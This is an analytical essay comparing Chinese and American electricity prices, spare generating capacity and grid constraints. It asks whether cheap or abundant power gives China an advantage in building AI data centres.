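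The more dramatic claims mix the two kinds of comparison. The Wall Street Journal has reported that some Chinese data centres pay less than half of American rates. That is true if the cheapest power in Ulanqab is compared with the American industrial average, but not if it is compared with what a large data centre in Texas would pay. Huang's factor of four to eight would need a Chinese price of 1.2 to 2.4 cents. No delivered price in the table is close to that, but Xie puts the cost of generating solar power at about 2 cents in 2025 and adds that transmission from the western deserts to the industrial east can easily double it.

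Caixin Global reports that Ulanqab's electricity prices can save a one-gigawatt data centre 5 billion yuan a year. Such a centre uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so electricity would have to be 0.57 yuan per kilowatt-hour cheaper in Ulanqab than elsewhere. That implies a price elsewhere of about 0.9 yuan, which is much higher than the official tariffs for large users. Compared with Henan's August price, the saving is closer to 3 billion yuan.

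### The provincial discounts

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* summarises a November 2025 Financial Times report that the local discounts of up to 50% were available in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. Only data centres using Chinese chips qualified for the discounts, which brought the price down to about 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Some local governments also offered cash incentives large enough to cover a data centre's running costs for about a year. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were among the companies that benefited.

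Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) explains that local governments paid for the discounts. They introduced them in response to complaints that followed Beijing's ban on certain Nvidia chips in September 2025. Provinces with plenty of power already wanted to attract data centres, and the discounts let them compete for projects while supporting Beijing's policy of replacing foreign chips.

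The reported 50% discount and final price of 0.4 yuan don't quite fit the other figures. Together they imply a starting price of 0.8 yuan, which is more than large users pay even in Henan. Tom's Hardware also reports that base prices in these provinces were about 30% lower than on the coast, so a starting price of 0.8 yuan would imply coastal prices above 1.1 yuan. The 50% was probably a maximum, or applied to only part of the bill. If the starting price was about 0.6 yuan, the typical discount would be closer to a third.

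Much of a discount that size would only have offset the extra electricity that Chinese chips use. Tom's Hardware says that switching to them raised data centres' power use by 30 to 50%. With a third off the price, a company's bill would have been 0 to 13% lower than before the switch. With half off, it would have been 25 to 35% lower.

It is unclear whether the three provinces still offer these discounts, but other kinds of local support have continued in 2026. Zhang and Xu (2026), in a newspaper on the website of China's statistics bureau, report that Jiujiang in Jiangxi province subsidises both computing and electricity and is seeking permission for lower power prices. GMT8 Press' *Guizhou* (2026) describes measures to reduce electricity costs for businesses in general, partly by changing peak and off-peak prices. The 0.30 to 0.35 yuan that data centres in Ulanqab were paying in August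 is below the discounted price of the previous November, though Caixin Global doesn't say whether it includes a subsidy.

Electricity subsidies become expensive as data centres multiply. Data centres in Ulanqab used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 85% more than a year earlier. At that rate of use, a discount of 0.2 yuan per kilowatt-hour would cost about 1.6 billion yuan ($240 million) a year. Nearby Hohhot's special fund for computing and AI is 128 million yuan a year, according to Lian (2026), and much of that goes on vouchers for computing, data and AI models. Local governments can afford to discount power for a few projects, but discounting it for tens of gigawatts of data centres would be much harder.

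### What cheaper power is worth

When the discounts became public, they left a gap of about 3.4 cents between the American industrial average, which was 9.0 cents in August 2025, and the discounted Chinese price of 5.6 cents. For a data centre that draws one gigawatt all year, the gap is worth:

*8.76 billion kWh × $0.034 = about $300 million a year*

The computing equipment costs far more than the electricity saving. Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the usual figure of $40 to $50 billion per gigawatt covers servers, networking and other computing equipment, but not the building or the power plants. Spread evenly over five years, the equipment costs $8 to $10 billion a year. The electricity saving is about 3% of that.

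Chinese data centres cost nearly as much per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a data centre in Ulanqab, which probably uses Huawei chips, cost $8.4 billion for 221 megawatts of computing equipment, or $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre cost $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts, which is almost exactly the same cost per gigawatt.

The result depends on how long the chips last and how wide the price gap is. The table shows the annual saving on electricity as a share of the annual cost of equipment, assuming equipment costs $45 billion per gigawatt.

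| Chip lifetime | Gap of 1 cent ($88 million a year) | Gap of 3.4 cents ($298 million) | Gap of 5 cents ($438 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.6% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| 8 years | 1.6% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

A gap of 5 cents is about the difference between the average American industrial price and the price in Ulanqab. Even if American power cost eight times as much as Chinese power, as in Huang's highest guess, the gap would be about 8.4 cents and the five-year saving would be 8% of the cost of the equipment. Including interest on the money borrowed to buy the chips would make all of these shares smaller. If the gigawatt refers only to the computing equipment, cooling would add perhaps a fifth to both the electricity used and the saving.

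On the same figures, a data centre drawing a gigawatt at 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour spends $844 million a year on electricity, about 9% of the combined cost of electricity and equipment. The share is 7% at Dominion's 7.5 cents and about 5% at Ulanqab's 4.8 cents. Electricity would have to cost about a dollar per kilowatt-hour to exceed the cost of equipment at current prices, so these figures don't support Xie's argument that electricity is the main cost of AI services.

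The time it takes to open a data centre has a larger effect than the price of its power. Dylan Patel says that compute typically rents for $10 to $15 billion per gigawatt a year, or $27 to $41 million a day. The $300 million a year saved through a 3.4-cent gap in power prices therefore equals 7 to 11 days of rent. If a company could open in Virginia two weeks sooner than in Ulanqab, the extra rent would cover the higher price of power for the first year. In practice, speed may favour China, where Caixin Global puts typical construction times at 6 to 12 months, compared with 12 to 24 in the United States. Opening six months earlier would bring in $5 to $7.5 billion in rent, equal to 17 to 25 years of savings on power, provided that there were chips to install.

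### When the price would matter more

Electricity matters more once a company has paid for its chips, because their purchase price no longer affects whether to keep running them. Suppose a gigawatt of old chips earns $700 million a year after staff and maintenance. At the average American price, their electricity costs $844 million a year, so the owner should switch them off. At Ulanqab's price, it costs about $420 million, so the owner makes about $280 million a year by keeping them on. Cheap power could therefore keep old chips in use longer in China, adding to its compute without new chip production. The number of old chips China has limits this effect.

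Low profit margins have a similar effect. If a company rents out a gigawatt of computing capacity for $10.5 billion a year and spends $10 billion to run it, including the cost of equipment, saving $300 million on electricity would raise its profit by 60%, from $500 million to $800 million. The same saving would matter much less to a leading AI company. Dylan Patel says Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 million per megawatt, or $50 billion per gigawatt, so the saving would be 0.6% of revenue.

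Chinese companies are closer to the first case. Reuters says Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance are in a "race to the bottom" on the price of AI services. In such a market, cutting the cost of inference (running finished models for users) by a few per cent can decide who makes money, so companies have good reason to put that work where power is cheapest if users can tolerate the delay. But the most price-sensitive work does not always get the cheapest power. Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud told Caixin Global that inference is moving east to be near users, while training moves west for cheap energy.

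Xie expects electricity to become a larger cost than equipment. At the American industrial price, five years of electricity for a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about $4.2 billion. The cost of equipment would have to fall below that, to less than a tenth of its current level.

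## Estimating how much spare power China has

China sells power cheaply to some data centres, but the claim that this could shift the balance of AI compute also depends on China having a large amount of power that no one else is using. Installed capacity alone overstates that amount. A better estimate narrows the figure to what the plants produce on average, then to what is left after other users' demand has grown, then to what the plants can guarantee at the hour of highest demand, and finally to what can reach a data centre.

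### Installed capacity and average output

China had 3,890 gigawatts of installed capacity at the end of 2025, according to GMTEight's *National Energy Administration* (2026), about three times the American total. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours that year, for an average output of 1,210 gigawatts. That was 31% of its installed capacity, compared with 39% in the United States.

China's National Energy Administration publishes a slightly higher figure. It reports that plants ran for the equivalent of 3,119 hours at full output in 2025, a capacity factor of 36%. This average excludes plants smaller than six megawatts, which means it leaves out most rooftop solar. The average fell by 312 hours from 2024, when the capacity factor was 39%.

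Wind and solar explain most of the difference between capacity and output. They made up 47.3% of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22% of its generation that year, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). Adjusted for panels and turbines added during the year, the capacity factor of wind and solar was about 16%, compared with about 47% for all other plants combined.

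China added 543 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026). Articles often wrongly give that figure for 2024, when China added 429 gigawatts. The pace slowed in the first half of 2026, when China added 160 gigawatts, according to Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026). Solar additions fell by 66% from a year earlier, which China Energy News (2026) attributes to a rush to install panels in 2025, changes in power pricing and the grid's difficulty absorbing more solar power.

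The government's energy plan for 2026 to 2030 sets a target of 5,400 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030. That is about 1,500 gigawatts more than in 2025, or 300 a year. In February, Bloomberg's research arm, BloombergNEF, had forecast that China would add 3,400 gigawatts over five years, more than twice the increase in the plan. That would require adding about 680 gigawatts a year, more than China has ever added in one year.

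### What is left after demand grows

Chinese factories, homes and electric cars use more electricity each year, so only part of the new supply is available to data centres. Consumption reached 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, up 5%, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). The increase was about 500 billion kilowatt-hours, or an average of 57 gigawatts over the 8,760 hours in a year.

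The table converts the capacity added in 2025 to average output and subtracts that growth.

| | Wind and solar | All other plants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity added in 2025 | 430 GW | 113 GW | 543 GW |
| Capacity factor | 16% | 47% | |
| Average output in a full year | 69 GW | 53 GW | 122 GW |
| Growth in demand | | | 57 GW |
| Left over | | | 65 GW |

The 543 gigawatts of new capacity therefore yield a surplus of about 65 gigawatts. People who apply the official capacity factor of 36% to all 543 gigawatts get 193 gigawatts of output and a surplus of 136, about twice as much. They wrongly assume that the new plants resemble the old ones, when about four-fifths of the new capacity is wind and solar.

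Even the 65 gigawatts are mostly potential output. China's power plants can't sell electricity that no one uses, so some run for fewer hours when supply outgrows demand. The wind and solar plants in the table would cover the growth in demand with only 12 gigawatts to spare, and the rest of the surplus depends on coal and other plants running as much as they did before. The match was even closer in actual output, where growth in wind, solar and biomass generation equalled 97.1% of the growth in consumption in 2025, as 丁, 孙 and 杨 (2026) report in *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%*.

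Demand will probably grow faster from now on. Yang Kun of the China Electricity Council (CEC), the power industry's association, told China Energy News that consumption would rise by about 600 billion kilowatt-hours a year, to 13.5 trillion in 2030. In the same article, the engineer Liu Jizhen calculates that clean power plants built over five years will supply about 80% of that increase. Coal and gas plants would have to supply the rest, so if these forecasts are right, China's new wind and solar farms alone won't create a surplus.

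### Reserve margins and the hour of highest demand

China's reserve margin, when calculated from installed capacity, is even larger than the 80 to 100% that Fishman gave. China had 4,040 gigawatts of capacity at the end of June 2026, and the CEC expected demand to peak at 1,570 to 1,630 gigawatts during the year, as Sxcoal reports. With a peak of 1,600 gigawatts, the margin is about 150%.

But China ran short of electricity in 2021 and 2022, as Bloomberg's *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (2025) notes. If the reserve margin was at least 80% in those years, much of that reserve capacity can't have been available when users needed it.

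The margin falls quickly as the count moves closer to firm capacity:

| What counts as capacity in mid-2026 | GW | Margin over a peak of 1,600 GW |
|---|---|---|
| All installed capacity | 4,040 | 153% |
| All plants except wind and solar | 2,090 | 31% |
| 85% of those plants, to allow for repairs and low rivers | 1,780 | 11% |

The last row is a rough estimate. The 85% is an assumption, and the row counts no power from batteries or from wind farms, which usually produce some at the peak. The estimate is consistent with the one official figure on the subject, from a power-system plan that the National Energy Administration and China's main planning agency published in August 2026. The plan puts the country's "supply adequacy" below 1.1 in 2025 and requires it to be above 1.1 by 2030. It doesn't define the term, but if the term has its usual meaning of dependable supply divided by peak demand,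 China's margin in 2025 was under 10%.

The plan's targets for 2030 also show that little of the new capacity is firm. Non-fossil sources are to make up 65% of installed capacity and 50% of generation, but only about 40% of what the planners call "power support", which appears to mean dependable supply at peak demand.

The CEC makes a similar adjustment in its yearly forecasts. 廖 (2026) reports in *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告* that the council expected China to add more than 400 gigawatts in 2026 but only about 100 gigawatts of "effective" generating capacity, roughly matching the growth in peak demand. By that measure, China's firm surplus would stay about the same in 2026.

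Fishman's number is probably right as a ratio of installed capacity to demand, and it reflects how much China builds. But measured by dependable output, China's margin looks closer to 10% than to 100%.

### Goldman Sachs's 400 gigawatts

The most quoted estimate of China's spare power comes from Hongcen Wei and two colleagues at the bank Goldman Sachs, who forecast in November 2025 that China would have about 400 gigawatts of "effective" spare capacity by 2030. Cingari (2025) reports in *America Could Lose AI Race Against China Due To Power Crunch* that this would equal 25% of peak summer demand and more than three times the 120 gigawatts that all the world's data centres were expected to need.

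Goldman's definition is stricter than Fishman's. Wallstreetcn's *Electricity changes the AI competition landscape!* (2025) describes effective spare capacity as a measure of reliability during peak demand. China's installed capacity exceeds its peak demand by far more than 25%, so Goldman's analysts must have discounted wind and solar. Neither article gives the size of the discount, and the estimate is sensitive to it. China plans to have at least 2,800 gigawatts of wind and solar by 2030, so counting 15% of that as firm instead of 5% would add 280 gigawatts to the estimated surplus.

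One reason to doubt that all 400 gigawatts would be free for data centres is that every grid needs a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather. Grids typically aim for capacity at least 15% above peak demand, according to Insurance Journal (2026). If 400 gigawatts is 25% of peak demand, the peak is 1,600 gigawatts, and a 15% reserve would take up 240 of the 400 gigawatts, leaving 160.

The other is the peak. Goldman's figures imply a peak of 1,600 gigawatts in 2030, but the CEC expected China to reach about that level in 2026. If peak demand then grows as fast as consumption, it will be close to 2,000 gigawatts by 2030. The power-system plan also points to a peak of about 2,000 gigawatts, because its target is to cut demand at peak times by more than 100 gigawatts, which it also gives as more than 5% of the peak.

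The table shows how much depends on that.

| Assumption for 2030 | Peak demand | Firm supply | Above the peak | After a 15% reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman's forecast as reported | 1,600 GW | 2,000 GW | 400 GW | 160 GW |
| Same margin of 25%, higher peak | 2,000 GW | 2,500 GW | 500 GW | 200 GW |
| Same firm supply, higher peak | 2,000 GW | 2,000 GW | 0 | 300 GW short |
| Government's adequacy target of 1.1, just met | 2,000 GW | 2,200 GW | 200 GW | 100 GW short |

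A shortfall in the last column means that China would have a thinner reserve than grids usually want, not that it would have blackouts. China could make up some of the difference by paying factories to cut their power use for a few hours. Goldman may have measured peak demand differently from the CEC, in which case the second row would be closest to what Goldman's analysts meant.

Chinese forecasters are less optimistic than Goldman. In *2026年及"十五五"全国电力供需形势分析展望*, 汲, 段 and colleagues (2026) expect supply to be "loose in the early stage and tight in the later stage" between 2026 and 2030. They work for the research institute of State Grid, the country's largest grid company, which has an interest in arguing for more investment. But their forecast is consistent with the government's decision to make supply adequacy a binding target, which would make little sense if planners expected hundreds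 of gigawatts to sit idle.

### The size of the need

China may not need a large surplus to power its data centres, because they use so little of its electricity. Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, in *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, count 32 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds at the end of 2025 and 28 more due by 2030. They expect these to use 289 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, about 2.3% of the country's total. BloombergNEF forecasts a similar share, 2%, and attributes only 6% of the growth in Chinese demand between 2024 and 2030 to data centres.

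If China built another 50 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, on top of those 28, and ran them at full power all year, they would use 438 billion kilowatt-hours, or 14% of the growth in consumption that the CEC already expects. They would also need 50 gigawatts of firm capacity, about half of what China was due to add in 2026 alone. That is a big undertaking, but China builds on this scale and could manage it in five years if it started the power plants along with the data centres.

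Coal plants could supply much of the energy. They generated 49.7% of China's electricity in the first half of 2026, which means they ran at a little under half of their capacity. Fishman told Roytburg that China could fall back on idle coal plants if AI outgrew the country's renewables. "It's not preferable," he said, "but it's doable." He is clearly right for most hours of the year, but in the few hours when demand peaks, those plants are already running. A data centre that could switch to batteries or slow down its work at those times would have access to far more Chinese power than one that needs full supply every hour.

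So China's advantage lies more in how quickly it can add and connect power than in how much firm power it has unused. Fishman told Bloomberg that getting a grid connection is "a non-issue in China" for new data centres. State Grid and its smaller southern counterpart are also spending heavily. Zheng (2026) reports in *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* that grid investment will reach a record 5 trillion yuan (about $740 billion) over five years.

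### Surplus in the west, shortages in the east

Surpluses and shortages also occur in different places, which a national total can hide. China's best sites for wind and solar are in the deserts and grasslands of the north and west, while most of its factories and cities are in the east and south. When western plants can produce more power than local users and transmission lines can take, grid operators limit their output.

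The government accepts a good deal of this waste. Its power-system plan aims to use about 90% of available wind and solar output nationwide, with regional minimums of 95%, 90% or 85%. Under the energy plan, wind and solar would supply 30% of all electricity in 2030. If China discarded 10% of its wind and solar output that year, it would lose about 450 billion kilowatt-hours, an average of 51 gigawatts. That is more than Selvaraju and colleagues expect all Chinese data centres to use in 2030.

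Very little of the curtailed power would suit a data centre, which needs a steady supply. Operators curtail solar farms around midday and wind farms on windy nights, and the surplus can disappear within hours. A company that spent tens of billions of dollars on chips and ran them only during those hours would lose far more from the idle time than it saved on electricity.

China's west-to-east transmission lines could carry 340 gigawatts in 2025, and the government wants them to carry more than 420 by 2030. That is an increase of about a quarter, while wind and solar capacity is due to grow by about half. Some of the new panels will be on eastern rooftops and need no long lines, but the slower growth in transmission suggests that curtailment will continue. Under the energy plan, eastern regions are also supposed to meet 70% of the growth in their energy use from local sources.

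Much of the western power that reaches power lines already has buyers. Inner Mongolia, Yunnan, Shanxi, Xinjiang and Sichuan each had a net outflow of more than 100 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to 丁 and colleagues. That averages at least 11 gigawatts each. If a new data centre in Inner Mongolia uses power that would otherwise have gone to a factory near Beijing, another source has to replace it.

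The shortages of 2022 show how spare power can run out. That summer, a drought emptied reservoirs in the south-west during extreme heat, so hydropower output fell sharply just as people turned on their air conditioning. The region could no longer meet its own needs and sent less power to other regions. In December, a cold spell left nearly ten provincial grids short of spare supply, according to the Chinese think tank iGDP (2024).

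Guangdong had the same problem on a smaller scale. Demand peaked at 142 gigawatts in July 2022, but the province had only 69 gigawatts of hydro, wind, solar, nuclear and other renewable capacity, and the weather had reduced its supply from the west. iGDP found that coal plants covered most of the gap. Solar panels in Gansu would not have helped a data centre in Guangdong that week.

China has built a great deal since then, and Jiang Debin of the CEC told Zheng that the country maintains "relatively sufficient reserve capacity". The council still expected supply to be tight at peak times in parts of the south-west, centre and east in the summer of 2026, but thought transfers between provinces would largely fix this. The government plans to raise the capacity for these transfers from 80 to 120 gigawatts by 2030. The largest data centre clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, outside the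 regions the council named.

### Connecting data centres to wind and solar farms

If western power can't easily reach eastern users, some of those users could move west instead. This has been official policy for data centres since 2022, and the energy plan of June 2026 ties it more closely to electricity. Ma (2026) notes in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* that the plan for 2021 to 2025 listed data centres as a kind of new infrastructure, while the new plan refers to "computing power" and presents it as a source of demand that can absorb surplus wind and solar output.

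The main tool is "green direct connection", in which a wind or solar farm supplies a user over a dedicated line without first feeding the public grid. The power doesn't need capacity on a long-distance line, so a farm that would otherwise face curtailment can sell more of what it produces. Ma points out that the largest data centre clusters are in regions with the highest curtailment. That fits his reading of the plan, although low power prices would also have drawn data centres there.

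He also sees an industrial motive, because data centres would give solar manufacturers another market at home. China exported a record 68 gigawatts of solar panels in March 2026, and its trading partners were complaining.

Wang and Dai (2026), in a newspaper article on the website of China's statistics bureau, describe a two-gigawatt solar farm in Shandong province that directly feeds an aluminium supplier's nearby alumina refinery. They expect the farm to produce just over 3 billion kilowatt-hours a year once complete, a capacity factor of about 17%. Renewable power covers 20 to 25% of the energy the refinery uses, so even with a direct connection, most of its energy comes from other sources.

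The same calculation applies to data centres. In Zhongwei, a city in the north-western region of Ningxia, China's first large project to supply data centres directly with renewable power started in May 2026. It has 500 megawatts of solar panels, and another 1.5 gigawatts of wind power are planned, according to Xie. At the national capacity factor of 16%, the panels would average about 80 megawatts. The full two gigawatts would average about 320 megawatts, or somewhat more because wind turbines usually run for more hours than solar panels. Over a year, the completed project would therefore generate as much electricity as a data centre about a sixth of its size consumes.

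Horinger, the Inner Mongolian cluster that includes Huawei's data centre, has a similar demonstration project, with wind, solar and storage on one site. The Huawei centre alone needs about 200 megawatts, so matching its yearly use would take about 1.3 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity at the national average capacity factor.

A data centre whose wind and solar supply matches its consumption over a year can still run short at night. A 200-megawatt data centre uses 2.8 million kilowatt-hours in a 14-hour winter night. Batteries that last four hours, the duration the government wants from new storage on the public grid, would cover less than a third of that. On a windless night, the centre would have to draw the rest from the grid, probably from a coal plant.

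## Judging whether electricity limits the American build-out

China's ability to add power quickly would help it catch up only if a lack of power were slowing the United States. The test is whether the United States would be running more AI chips today if it had more electricity.

### What counts as a binding limit

Electricity limits American compute if more power would lead to more compute. That is true only if chips are sitting unused for lack of power, or if companies are ordering fewer chips because they can't power more.

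High prices alone don't show that electricity limits the American build-out, because a data centre can pay the higher price and keep running. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that wholesale electricity in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states cost 76% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres.

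Long queues for grid connections don't show that electricity limits the national build-out either, because a company stuck in a queue can build somewhere else. In 2025, Larry Ellison of Oracle, a partner in OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, said the site could grow to 20 buildings, but The Information reported that the Texas grid operator could supply only eight for the time being. OpenAI looked for other sites, including in Wisconsin and Michigan. The power shortage limited the Abilene campus, but it would reduce the national total only if OpenAI failed to find enough power elsewhere.

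The best direct evidence that electricity limits the build-out is Microsoft's disclosure in late 2025 that it had chips in storage for lack of power. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, written earlier that year, makes the broader claim that the largest cloud companies couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they already owned. So electricity limited at least one of the biggest chip buyers in 2025, and perhaps several.

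Counting idle chips can miss a power shortage that leads companies to order fewer chips. A company that expects 200 megawatts at a site will order chips for 200 megawatts, and none of them will sit idle. If many companies were limiting their orders for lack of power, chipmakers would have unsold stock or would cut production. Instead, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the world had at the end of 2025. Nvidia does seem to worry about the risk. The Information's *How Nvidia Is Trying to Solve the Data Center Power Bottleneck* quotes Huang as saying in September 2026 that the company tracks "every single gigawatt of land, power and shell around the world".

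### The case that power is the limit

The American grid's effective spare capacity fell from 26% to 19% in the five years to November 2025, according to Goldman Sachs analysts cited by Cingari. They consider 15% critically tight, and 8 of the 13 regional power markets were already at or below that level. American demand peaks at roughly 760 gigawatts, so the four percentage points above that threshold equal about 30 gigawatts, all of it in the other five markets. Goldman expected most regions to be below 15% by 2030, even on conservative assumptions.

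A margin below 15% raises the risk of shortages on extreme days, but it doesn't oblige a utility to refuse new customers. By the same measure, Goldman forecast a 25% margin for China in 2030, so the two countries' margins are closer than talk of an "electron gap" suggests.

CSIS attributes the shrinking margin to wind and solar farms replacing coal plants. Installed capacity grew by 172 gigawatts between 2010 and early 2025, but firm capacity stayed flat or fell. CSIS used the ratings that PJM, the largest regional grid, gives each type of plant for its likely contribution at peak demand. Coal gets 84%, gas 78%, onshore wind 34% and solar 13%. At those ratings, replacing one gigawatt of coal takes about 1.1 gigawatts of gas or 6.5 gigawatts of solar.

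CSIS concludes that the United States has effectively no spare electricity capacity, and that each new gigawatt of data centres needs a new gigawatt of firm capacity in the same region. Its estimate of spare capacity is lower than Goldman's 19%, probably because CSIS treats the reserve for breakdowns and heatwaves as already committed. CSIS calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity.

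Demand forecasts add to the concern. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Morgan Stanley has forecast that American data centres could be 44 gigawatts short within three years, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China vs U.S*. NERC projects that summer peak demand across North America will grow by more than 224 gigawatts in ten years, 69% more growth than it had projected a year earlier (Fortune, 2026).

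Connecting to the grid has become slower. The median power plant waited less than 20 months to join the grid in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). Before connecting a plant or a large user, the grid operator has to model how the addition would change the flow of power at peak demand, decide which lines and substations need upgrading, and estimate the cost. If one project then withdraws, the operator may have to repeat the studies for the projects behind it in the queue. Data centres in Northern Virginia faced waits of up to seven years, CSIS reports.

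Equipment is scarce too. Long and Lee (2025) report in *Bridging the Gap*, a Goldman Sachs Global Institute paper, that the main gas turbine makers have backlogs running to 2029 or later. AlgeriaTech's *$650 Billion Looking for Power It Cannot Find* gives a wait of two to three years for large transformers, which lower high-voltage electricity to a voltage a data centre can use. Transformers and switches make up less than a tenth of a data centre's cost, but it can't open without them.

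Rob Gramlich, a grid consultant, told Fortune that after 25 years of little growth in demand, American utilities had "got out of practice" at building. Regaining the necessary skills and organisation takes time, even when money is plentiful.

### How queues and forecasts exaggerate the shortage

Grid connection queues contain many projects that no one will build. In Texas, large users were requesting about 226 gigawatts in late 2025, up from 63 a year earlier, according to Generate Capital's *December 2025 Newsletter* (2025). Data centres made up 73% of the requests. The total was more than two and a half times the Texas grid's record demand of 85.9 gigawatts.

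According to Works in Progress, a place in the grid connection queue costs little and may become valuable, so developers apply before they have customers, or apply in several places for the same project. Grid users and power companies have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests made since 2000. As the queue grows, developers have more reason to file speculative requests early.

A forecast that data centres will be 44 gigawatts short compares what developers want with what the forecaster expects the grid to supply. Nobody will be able to measure that shortfall later, because data centres can't use electricity that doesn't exist. The difference will turn into some mixture of late openings, cancelled projects, higher prices and privately built power plants. Only the late and cancelled projects reduce compute, and then only if the chips don't go elsewhere.

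Developers announced about 56 gigawatts of generating capacity beside data centres in 2024 and 2025, according to TrendForce. They would need to build 79% of it to cover Morgan Stanley's projected shortfall, which is unlikely given how many announced projects fail. Building half would cover nearly two-thirds of the shortfall.

### Gigawatts energised in 2026

The capacity that companies have energised, meaning connected to power and switched on, is a better test than any queue. The grid supplied about 64.4 gigawatts to American data centres in 2025, 25% more than the year before, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). That is an increase of about 13 gigawatts. These figures include ordinary cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining as well as AI, but exclude power that data centres generated for themselves.

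Reports disagree about how much data-centre capacity the United States will add in 2026. European Business Magazine says that developers planned to open about 140 large American data centres with 12 gigawatts of capacity that year, but only a third were under construction. Tech Jacks Solutions cites research by the insurer Allianz Trade that grid problems had delayed or cancelled about half of the 12 gigawatts, which would leave only about six gigawatts opening on time. But the figures Dylan Patel gave in August imply that the United States would add about 21 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026.

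The lower figure of 6 gigawatts is hard to reconcile with the growth of the two leading AI companies. Dylan Patel told the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI began 2026 with 2 gigawatts and Anthropic with slightly less, and that each would end the year with more than 5. Together they would add more than 6 gigawatts. He put their share at about 30% of the world's new compute, which implies that the world would add more than 20 gigawatts. If 70% of that is in the United States, the American total would be more than 14, which is below his own figure of 21 but well above 6. The 12-gigawatt list may leave out smaller projects and expansions of existing sites.

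If the United States had 70% of the world's 30 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity at the end of 2025, adding 14 to 21 gigawatts would bring it to roughly 35 to 42 gigawatts by the end of 2026. It could then reach 50 gigawatts, Anthropic's figure for 2028, in 2027. Even an increase of only 6 gigawatts in 2026 would provide about 4.5 million H100e at the average conversion rate, nearly four times the most that China would add.

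Many individual projects are nevertheless late. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50 to 60% of data centre projects to miss developers' timelines of one to two years (Arshad, 2026, *A 'mismatch in timing'*). In April 2026, Stargate had 0.3 gigawatts operating at Abilene, out of the 1.2 gigawatts its developers had expected by the middle of the year (Epoch AI, *AI energy use*). Late buildings, cooling systems or chips can also delay projects, so power isn't necessarily the reason.

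Companies show little sign of cutting orders. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. Long and Lee put the equivalent figure for 2025 at just over $300 billion. *‘A bend in the trajectory’* (Munis, 2026) reports that the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie found development slowing at the end of 2025, when developers added only 25 gigawatts of planned projects in a quarter. But that is still more than the country was connecting to power in a year. With such a long backlog, developers can plan fewer new projects without building any less.

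Chip supply could also explain why the build-out isn't faster. When Dwarkesh Patel asked why the world wouldn't add far more than 70 or 80 gigawatts in 2028, Dylan Patel spoke mainly about the machines that print advanced chips, which the Dutch company ASML makes using mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss. He expected production to reach about 100 machines a year by 2030, and he thought a buyer who paid $400 million for one could resell it for over a billion. He also described people buying gas turbines to resell at a profit, so turbines are scarce too. But if chip production determines how much AI compute the world can add, more American power would mainly change where the chips run and how soon they start.

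Electricity may become the tighter limit later. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov compare the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that American AI systems generate with the number the electricity supply could support. AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026) reports that, at 2024 levels, the systems produced about 125 tokens per person per day, against a limit of about 44,500. In the researchers' model, power replaces chips as the constraint by 2028. The 2024 gap probably reflects their assumptions more than idle power, since Microsoft ran short of power a year later. But the shift they predict is plausible, because the number of chips is growing much faster than the grid.

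On the evidence so far, electricity delays many American data centres and has left some chips idle, but it has not stopped the national total from growing very fast.

### Building around the grid

Epoch AI has made the best-known argument that the problem is manageable. *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, published there in December 2025 by Anson Ho and three colleagues, argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky, also at Epoch AI, wrote in July 2026 that American supply would "probably" keep up with data centres. He pointed out that American generation and demand have both barely grown for decades, so the slow growth in generation doesn't show that the country is unable to build. Companies willing to pay for chips can usually afford the electricity, which costs far less.

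On-site generation is the quickest way to get power with that money. When Elon Musk's xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply only 8 megawatts, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines, according to Works in Progress. CSIS says xAI rented portable generators, which cost much more to run than a large power plant. Ostrovsky says xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days this way.

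The turbine backlog limits how many companies can build on-site gas plants. Companies can outbid each other for turbines, but together they can't buy more than the factories make. CSIS reports that American power companies installed over 220 gigawatts of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, an average of 44 gigawatts a year. So the country has built at the necessary speed before, but turbine makers would have to expand before it could do so again. On-site plants also need fuel pipelines and spare machines, and TrendForce notes that most large campuses still rely on the public grid for backup.

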